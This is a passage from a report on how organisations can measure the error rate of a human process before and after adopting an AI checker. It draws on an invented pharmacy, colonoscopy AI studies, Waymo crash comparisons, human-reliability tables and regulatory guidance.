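Records made before the AI arrived aren't affected by later changes in staff skill. Auditors at the hypothetical pharmacy could mix a random sample of old orders with recent ones, hide the dates and apply today's rules to all of them, so that errors in both periods are measured the same way. Reading 500 orders from each of the 24 months before the AI would give them 12,000, enough to estimate the old error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. The monthly figures would also give some idea of the existing trend.

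The Polish study obtained its baseline in this way. Between April and October 2022, two of the researchers went through reports of examinations from both periods and filled in the same form for each. Nobody had to plan the baseline in advance, but the researchers could use only what was in the reports, so the study lacks withdrawal times and many of the reasons for examination.

The pharmacy's records would have similar gaps. They include the prescription and the label but not which tablets went into the bottle, so re-scoring can reveal a wrong dose on a label but not a bottle with the wrong drug in it. Staff may also have overwritten some errors when correcting them. If auditors compared this incomplete count with a full audit of today's orders, they would underestimate the old process's error rate and therefore the AI's gain.

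Changes in record-keeping can bias the result the other way. If an AI leads staff to write fuller notes, as at Penda, old records may look worse than new ones even if the care was the same.

Having the AI re-score the old orders would be easy but circular. In the earlier shadow-mode example, staff missed errors in 40 of 2,000 orders and the AI found 22 of them, so re-scoring would give an old error rate of 1.1%. The AI would find almost nothing in new orders, because staff would already have corrected the errors it flagged. It would appear to have removed nearly every error, when the true rate had fallen from 2.0% to 0.9%. The re-scoring needs human reviewers or an unrelated system.

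### Holding the AI back from a random share of cases

An organisation can keep using the AI for most cases and have a computer randomly pick a few for staff to handle without it. Both sets of cases come from the same months, staff and mix of work, so an existing trend can't distort the comparison. If the invented pharmacy withheld the AI from 5% of its orders, auditors would have 2,000 such orders a month to compare with 2,000 that the AI had checked. Detecting a half-point difference in error rates would take about five and a half months.

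The weakness is that the staff have all used the AI. Let H be the error rate on the held-back orders. As before, A is the rate with the AI and C is the rate there would have been if the AI had never arrived. Then

H − A = (C − A) + (H − C).

The last term is the effect of past AI use on unaided work. It is positive if staff have lost skill, which makes the AI look better than it is, and negative if they have learned from the AI. H − A is still the right figure for deciding whether to keep using the AI, but it doesn't show whether adopting the AI made the pharmacy safer.

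The term may also depend on whether staff know that the AI is off. Those who know, as the Polish doctors did, may take extra care, while those who don't may assume that it has already checked the order. As in shadow mode, a separate pharmacist could review these orders before the medicine leaves the pharmacy.

A Japanese hospital used a similar design for three years, installing the AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and dividing patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) matched 2,356 patients examined with the AI to 2,356 examined without it. Detection without the AI did not decline, and it rose among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas, so a hold-back at that hospital would probably have understated the AI's benefit. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a mostly favourable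 editorial, notes that the study covered a single centre and that its team included people who developed the AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without the AI (31) than with it (16), and suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so the AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors found them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but the groups may then also have differed in how many adenomas they had, which casts doubt on the comparison. Assigning patients at random would have been more reliable than matching them afterwards.

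### Comparing with a site that has not adopted the AI

Staff at a site without the AI have neither lost nor gained skill from it, so they can serve as a comparison group. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the US Veterans Health Administration gave colonoscopy AI to a random selection of its facilities. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 facilities that had the AI with 97 that did not, using 334,000 colonoscopies.

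In the veterans' study, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it, so the estimated effect was 4.9 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have lost skill on the unassisted examinations. Lost skill can't account for the gain in the veterans' study, because it compared different facilities and those with the AI improved on their own earlier record.

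Without earlier data, the study could only have compared 54.9% with 51.1%, a gap of 3.8 points. It would have missed more than a fifth of the effect, because the facilities with the AI started 1.1 points behind. Starting differences are usually small when sites are chosen at random, but sites that volunteer may differ from the others by more than the AI's effect.

Comparison sites also disappear when every facility adopts the AI. In *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News), Dominitz said the VA used the study's results in deciding to buy the AI for every facility. The study had not measured loss of skill or cancer outcomes, and the VA no longer has facilities without the AI to serve as controls for either.

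### Human crash rates and driverless cars

An organisation with no usable records or comparison site may have to borrow a human error rate from elsewhere. Evaluations of driverless cars are the most developed example. The cars replace drivers rather than oversee them, but their evaluators also need to know how people would have performed on the same work.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had by multiplying its mileage by a human crash rate for the areas where it operates, then compares that estimate with its own crashes. Over 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. By September, it had driven 271 million miles with 841 fewer injury crashes, again an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing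 Accidents by 82%* (2026).

These figures imply about 185 actual injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected from human drivers. The expected number comes entirely from the borrowed rate. If that rate were a quarter too high, Waymo would have avoided about 635 crashes instead of 841, still a 77.5% reduction.

The borrowed rate needs a correction for unreported crashes. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, but two human drivers who dent each other's bumpers may drive away without reporting it. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimated in 2023 that police records omit about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone. If police record 2.0 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, the corrected rate is 2.0 / (1 − 0.32), or 2.9. A driverless fleet with 1.2 per million would have 40% fewer injury crashes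 per mile than the uncorrected rate and 59% fewer than the corrected one.

The correction is uncertain. If 20% of human drivers' crashes went unreported, the same fleet would be 52% safer, and if 45% did, it would be 67% safer. The alternative, which Waymo (2023) suggested after its first million miles, is to count only the driverless crashes that a human driver would normally have reported. Those miles included two such collisions. This method requires someone to judge which crashes qualify. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, allows for differences in reporting on both sides. It also describes a comparison based on insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. That comparison also found substantial reductions.

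The human baseline also needs correcting for road type. Suppose people crash five times per million miles on city streets and once on motorways, and drive equally far on both, for an average of three. A driverless fleet that uses only city streets and crashes 2.5 times per million miles crashes 17% less often than the human average, but 50% less often than people on the same streets. Waymo therefore uses human crash rates for surface streets, excluding motorways.

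The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

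The matching was still imperfect. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speeds are less severe. Almost half of Waymo's miles were also driven with nobody in the car, so there were fewer people to injure. Both differences favor Waymo more in the injury figures than in the total crash rate.

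Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, finding data on driverless cars much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But the overall gap would disappear only if the human rate were more than three times too high, which seems unlikely. In San Francisco, a rate about 1.5 times too high would be enough.

Few AI checkers will show a gap as large as 68%, so an imperfectly matched baseline matters more for them. Lester and colleagues put real dispensing errors at about 1.5% of prescriptions. The invented pharmacy's error rate fell from 2.0% to 1.5% with the AI, but if it borrowed their figure as its baseline, it would conclude that the AI had achieved nothing.

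### Error probabilities from industry

Engineers who assess the risks of nuclear plants have used published tables of human error probabilities since the 1980s. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The handbook gives a 10% probability that someone using written materials to check another person's routine task will miss an error, with uncertainty bounds of 2% and 50%.

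To turn this into a baseline, the pharmacy would multiply it by the share of orders that arrive with an error, which auditors can still measure after the AI is in use. With 6.7% of orders faulty on arrival, the estimated error rate after a human check is 0.67%, with bounds of 0.13% and 3.4%. The pharmacy's 1.5% error rate with the AI would look like a doubling compared with the central estimate, but a fall of more than half compared with the upper bound.

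Another method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British engineer Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, adjusts for working conditions. An assessor starts with a base probability for the type of task and multiplies it, for each condition that makes errors more likely, by

(m − 1) × a + 1.

Here m is the largest effect the condition can have, and a is the assessor's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly it applies. The base error probability for a routine, highly practised, rapid task is 2%, and m for a shortage of time is 11. An assessor who sets a at 0.1 for a busy pharmacy gets an error probability of 4%, and one who sets it at 0.4 gets 10%. The result also depends on whether the assessor treats a whole order as one task or each of its steps as a separate task.

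Engineers built these methods to find the weakest steps in a system, and a rough figure is often enough for that. Many of the values rest on expert judgement, and they come from control rooms and industrial plants, not pharmacies. The methods can't show whether an AI cut errors by a quarter, but they can show that a baseline is implausible. If re-scored records put the pharmacy's old error rate at 0.1%, that would mean staff had missed only 1.5% of incoming errors, which is below even THERP's lower bound. A more likely explanation would be that most of the errors had left no trace in the records.

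## What should be settled before the AI is switched on, and who should measure?

A good baseline can still lead to a misleading result if managers decide how to use it after the AI is running. They can then choose among several measures and comparison periods and find reasons to leave out a bad month, and some combination will probably show a gain. A written plan removes these choices, as long as someone dates and circulates it before staff first see the AI's output.

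IHI advises health systems to settle, at a minimum, which metrics to report, how often to report them, and which results would trigger a formal review of whether to keep a tool. These rules apply to an AI already in use. Testing whether the AI made work safer also requires a baseline completed before the AI is switched on, a definition of the smallest worthwhile gain, and a rule for the final decision.

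### What the plan fixes

The main measure should describe the whole process, not just the AI's accuracy. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. It passed the usual accuracy test, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. Staff who get that many false alarms soon ignore them. A pharmacy that chose the AI's accuracy as its main measure could report success while just as many faulty orders reached patients as before.

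The smallest gain worth paying for depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy could hire an extra pharmacist for the price of the AI, and that this pharmacist would double-check the riskiest orders and stop about 200 faulty ones a month. An AI that stops fewer than 200 a month (0.5% of all orders) would be a poor purchase even if its effect is real.

The harms that would stop the roll-out need their own thresholds, and incident reports are a weak way to detect them. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Nicoleta Economou of Duke Health says that hospitals have no standard way to tell when an AI contributed to a safety event. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) describes a case that is especially hard to spot, in which the AI raises no alert, the clinician takes this as reassurance and misses the problem,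 and the incident report records a human error. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often this happens. Auditors can avoid relying on incident reports by sampling the orders that the AI passed as well as those it flagged.

Baseline measurement should end the day before staff first see the AI's output. If the end date is not fixed in advance, managers can wait for a month with unusually many errors and stop there, and regression to the mean will then look like a gain from the AI.

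The decision rule also needs a date. Managers who test for success every month and stop at the first good result will often be wrong. If they run ten evenly spaced tests as data accumulate, each at the 5% significance level, an AI with no effect has about a 19% chance of appearing to have one at least once. Managers can still check for harm every month, because a false alarm leads only to a pause and an investigation.

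### A plan for the invented pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy and a similar one in the same hospital group have each audited 2,000 orders a month since April 2025, and both have an error rate of about 2.0%. The plan could fit on half a page.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of 2,000 randomly chosen finished orders a month in which auditors find an error that staff missed, using the April 2025 definitions |
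| Baseline | April 2025 to March 2027, closing on 31 March 2027 |
| AI starts | 1 April 2027; April and May don't count, because staff are still learning |
| Period counted | June 2027 to May 2028 |
| Control group | The similar pharmacy, which gets no AI before the decision |
| Smallest gain worth having | A fall 0.5 percentage points larger than the control's (200 orders a month) |
| Reasons to pause at once | 59 or more errors in one month's audit; ten or more orders in a month causing serious harm; over 3% of urgent orders late for two months running |
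| Decision in July 2028 | Keep the AI if the 95% interval for the gain is entirely above zero. Remove it if the interval is entirely below 0.5 points. Otherwise continue for six months, then remove it unless the interval is above zero. |
| Who measures | Two auditors from the group's quality office, who can't see the AI's flags |
| New model versions | The vendor gives notice and the pharmacy logs the date; the audit doesn't change |

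The thresholds for pausing the AI come from the record of human errors. An audit with 59 errors is above the upper limit of the pharmacy's control chart. Four orders a month usually cause serious harm, and at that rate chance alone would produce a month with ten or more only about once in ten years.

The gain is the fall at this pharmacy minus the fall at the control, and with this many orders its 95% interval is about 0.3 points either way. An AI with a true gain of 0.5 points would pass in July 2028 about nine times in ten, and one with no true gain would pass about one time in forty. If the months vary by more than chance would explain, the evaluation will have to run longer. The rule doesn't require a measured gain of 0.5 points, because an AI with a true gain of exactly 0.5 points would fall short half the time.

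Suppose the error rate falls to 1.5% at this pharmacy and to 1.7% at the control. The gain is 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.49, so the pharmacy would have to remove the AI, by a narrow margin. The AI may be stopping 80 faulty orders a month, but the extra pharmacist would stop about 200.

### Why the vendor and the buyer shouldn't measure

A vendor benefits from a good result and may lose little if that result is wrong. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, said at a Duke Health event covered by Healthcare Innovation that vendors of electronic records usually have contracts that leave liability with the hospital, and that he sees something similar happening with AI. The managers who chose the AI also have a stake, because a poor result would reflect on their judgement.

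Neither has to cheat to bias the result. Many audited orders are borderline, and someone who hopes for a low count will tend to excuse more of them. The vendor team had a defensible argument for relabelling reasonable inferences in AI-written notes as acceptable, and the relabelling cut the flagged rate by almost three-quarters.

Financial incentives have distorted official error rates. States audit their own payments under SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. The federal government penalises states whose error rates stay high, and it paid bonuses to those with low rates until a 2018 law ended them. In 2015 the Agriculture Department's inspector general concluded that the states' reviews understated the errors, and the department published no national rate for that fiscal year or the next. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal claims that they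 had reported inaccurate rates after hiring a consultant to help lower their error rates. These problems arose even though federal staff were rechecking a sample of each state's cases. Charges based on error rates, which begin as early as October 2027, will give states a further reason to report low rates.

By contrast, observers of the English infection programme found hardly any manipulation. But the Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013), which reports lessons from the same research, concluded that hospitals counted infections too inconsistently to be compared, and urged caution before attaching rewards or penalties to such figures. A pharmacy director whose bonus depended on the AI's success could reclassify many borderline cases in its favour.

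IHI describes organisations where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly own each AI. That is a sensible way to run a tool, but all three are responsible for its success, so someone else should judge whether it worked. This could be a quality office that reports to a different executive, or auditors swapped with another hospital. Outsiders know less about the work and may misread an unusual order, so pharmacists can help write the definitions and challenge individual verdicts, as long as they don't know which period an order comes from.

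An independent auditor also needs access. Before signing the contract, the hospital should secure access to the AI's logs, notice of model changes, the right to run the AI in shadow mode and the right to publish the results.

### What rules and guidance ask for in late 2026

Most official texts ask organisations to monitor the AI. None of those below tells them to measure their own error rate before it arrives.

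The FDA regulates medical device makers, so it has little reason to ask how well a hospital's staff performed before adopting a device. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the FDA requested comments on metrics, how clinicians' use affects a device, and drift, meaning a change in performance as patients or practices change. It did not ask about the human process that the device joins or replaces.

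In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" when its outputs have no single right answer. The FDA also wants makers to set acceptance criteria in advance and to use judges who are independent of both the device company and the model's developer, even when the judge is a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, quotes the main proposals in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

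That human baseline is not the buyer's own. If the median pharmacist catches 80% of errors and the invented pharmacy's staff catch 70%, an AI that matches the median could help this pharmacy a lot but another very little.

The FDA paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices.

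The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, is better placed to ask for a baseline. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which it wrote with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025, tells hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, check it on local data and keep monitoring it. One item is "assessing use-case relevant outcomes", which could include the pharmacy's error rate. But the guidance doesn't mention measuring that outcome before the AI starts, and it allows monitoring dashboards supplied by vendors.

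In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate based on this work. 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff, reports that the certificate covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, and is awarded to organisations, not AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a health network. The certificate is evidence that a hospital supervises its AI, but not that its care became safer. The "baseline controls" in the playbooks announced in CHAI (2026) are minimum governance practices, such as having an AI policy, not measured error rates.

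In preparing its guidance, the Joint Commission also reviewed the National Academy of Medicine's AI code of conduct. The academy is now drafting a national patient-safety strategy that calls for automated, standardised measurement across health care. Such a system would also give every hospital a baseline, but the draft does not require hospitals to collect one before adopting an AI.

NIST's voluntary playbook for managing AI risk suggests documenting "pre- vs post-deployment system performance". "System" here means the AI, so this compares the AI's test results with its results in use. The playbook also comes nearest to a decision rule, because in it NIST asks organisations to determine whether an AI achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead, and notes that an AI may not be the right solution.

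The EU's AI Act is binding law, though its duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Article 72 requires the companies that supply such systems to collect data on their performance in use, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to monitor their operation. Article 27 requires some users, including public bodies, to describe the process in which they will use the AI, but the description doesn't have to include an error rate.

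| Text | Force | What it covers | Measure of the human process |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2025 request for comment | None | Monitoring of the device | None |
| FDA, 2026 discussion paper | None | Tests before sale, monitoring after | Clinician panel or median clinician, for some devices |
| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | Voluntary | Local checks and monitoring of the AI | None |
| NIST playbook | Voluntary | AI performance before and after deployment | None |
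| EU AI Act | Law, high-risk duties pending | Monitoring by supplier and user | Description only |

The FDA is also considering whether to accept less certainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because pre-sale studies are expensive and test only one version of a model. If the FDA agrees, hospitals will install more devices with unproven benefits, and a hospital without a baseline will be unable to judge them.

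### Delay

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that overly strict or overly loose rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The same objection applies to a hospital that delays an AI to measure its own baseline. If the AI would stop 200 faulty orders a month, a six-month wait would let 1,200 more through. That could lead to about six more cases of serious harm, if harm rises in proportion to errors.

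Much of this delay is avoidable. Auditors can start while the hospital is still negotiating the contract and connecting the software, and they can re-score old orders. The baseline can also be shorter when the expected benefit is larger. Detecting a halving of errors takes only about five weeks of audits before the AI is switched on and five weeks after, if error rates were not already rising or falling. A long baseline is needed mainly when the expected gain is small, which is also when delay does the least harm.

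A person's final check may not make it safe to start without a baseline. According to Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani said at the Duke event that 75% of physicians in simulations missed an error in a message that an AI had drafted for them.

The objection holds where randomised trials in similar places have already found a large benefit, or where the human process is plainly dangerous. A hospital in that position should install the AI in stages and use the waiting sites as the control group. The objection also applies to part of the pharmacy's own plan. The control pharmacy goes without the AI for 15 months, and if the AI would have stopped 200 faulty orders a month there, 3,000 will reach patients in that time. The hospital group can justify withholding the AI only while it doesn't know whether the AI works.

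### Cost

Most health systems lack the staff and money for thorough monitoring, according to IHI. If an auditor takes three minutes per order, the pharmacy's 2,000 audits take 100 hours a month. Small clinics can spare far less staff time. CHCANYS, New York State's association of community health centres, lists thin compliance teams, weak IT and little bargaining power with vendors among the centres' difficulties. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that in some hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and sometimes draws blood, which is one reason the certificate doesn't prescribe roles.

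A small clinic has fewer orders to audit as well as a smaller budget, so it needs longer to detect a change in its error rate. A clinic that fills 1,500 orders a month would have to audit every order for more than seven months before the AI is switched on, and for as long again afterwards, to detect a fall in its error rate from 2.0% to 1.5%.

Planted errors are cheaper, though they have the limits described earlier. If staff catch 70% of them without the AI and 87% with it, the sample-size formula gives a sample of only about 90 planted errors per period, or 15 a month for six months. Clinics that buy the same AI could also pool their audits if they use the same definitions and reviewers.

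Low-risk tools may not need a baseline. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patients, and an AI that schedules appointments is much further from those decisions than one that checks doses.

The cost objection is sound for a very small clinic, because no local study it could afford would detect a modest gain. Such a clinic can reasonably adopt an AI based on evidence from similar places, but it shouldn't then claim that its own error rate fell.

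### Changing models

AI devices can change without a new application to the regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA can approve a maker's plan for future changes in advance, and changes that follow the plan then need no further submission. Innolitics notes that a cloud company could also alter the underlying model without telling the device's maker.

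Model updates don't make the baseline out of date, because it measures people, but they do make the estimate of the AI's effect less relevant over time. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the pharmacy's year of counted data covers about four versions. The result then fairly shows whether buying this service made the pharmacy safer, but it is a weaker guide to the fifth version.

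The pharmacy can test each new version on stored cases. Its month in shadow mode left 134 orders with known errors, and the AI caught 107 of them, or 80%, with an interval of about seven points either way. If a new version caught only 80 of the 134, the pharmacy would have reason to refuse the update. The pharmacy should keep these cases out of the vendor's training data and add error-free orders to measure false alarms. It can't learn from stored cases how staff will respond to the new version, so it has to continue the monthly audit.

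The objection is strongest for small gains. An evaluation that needs 31 months of data would span about ten versions at that pace, and most of them would have been replaced by the time it finished. The human baseline also becomes outdated over that time, as staff leave and those who remain gain or lose skill from using the AI. A control group or a random hold-back keeps the comparison current.
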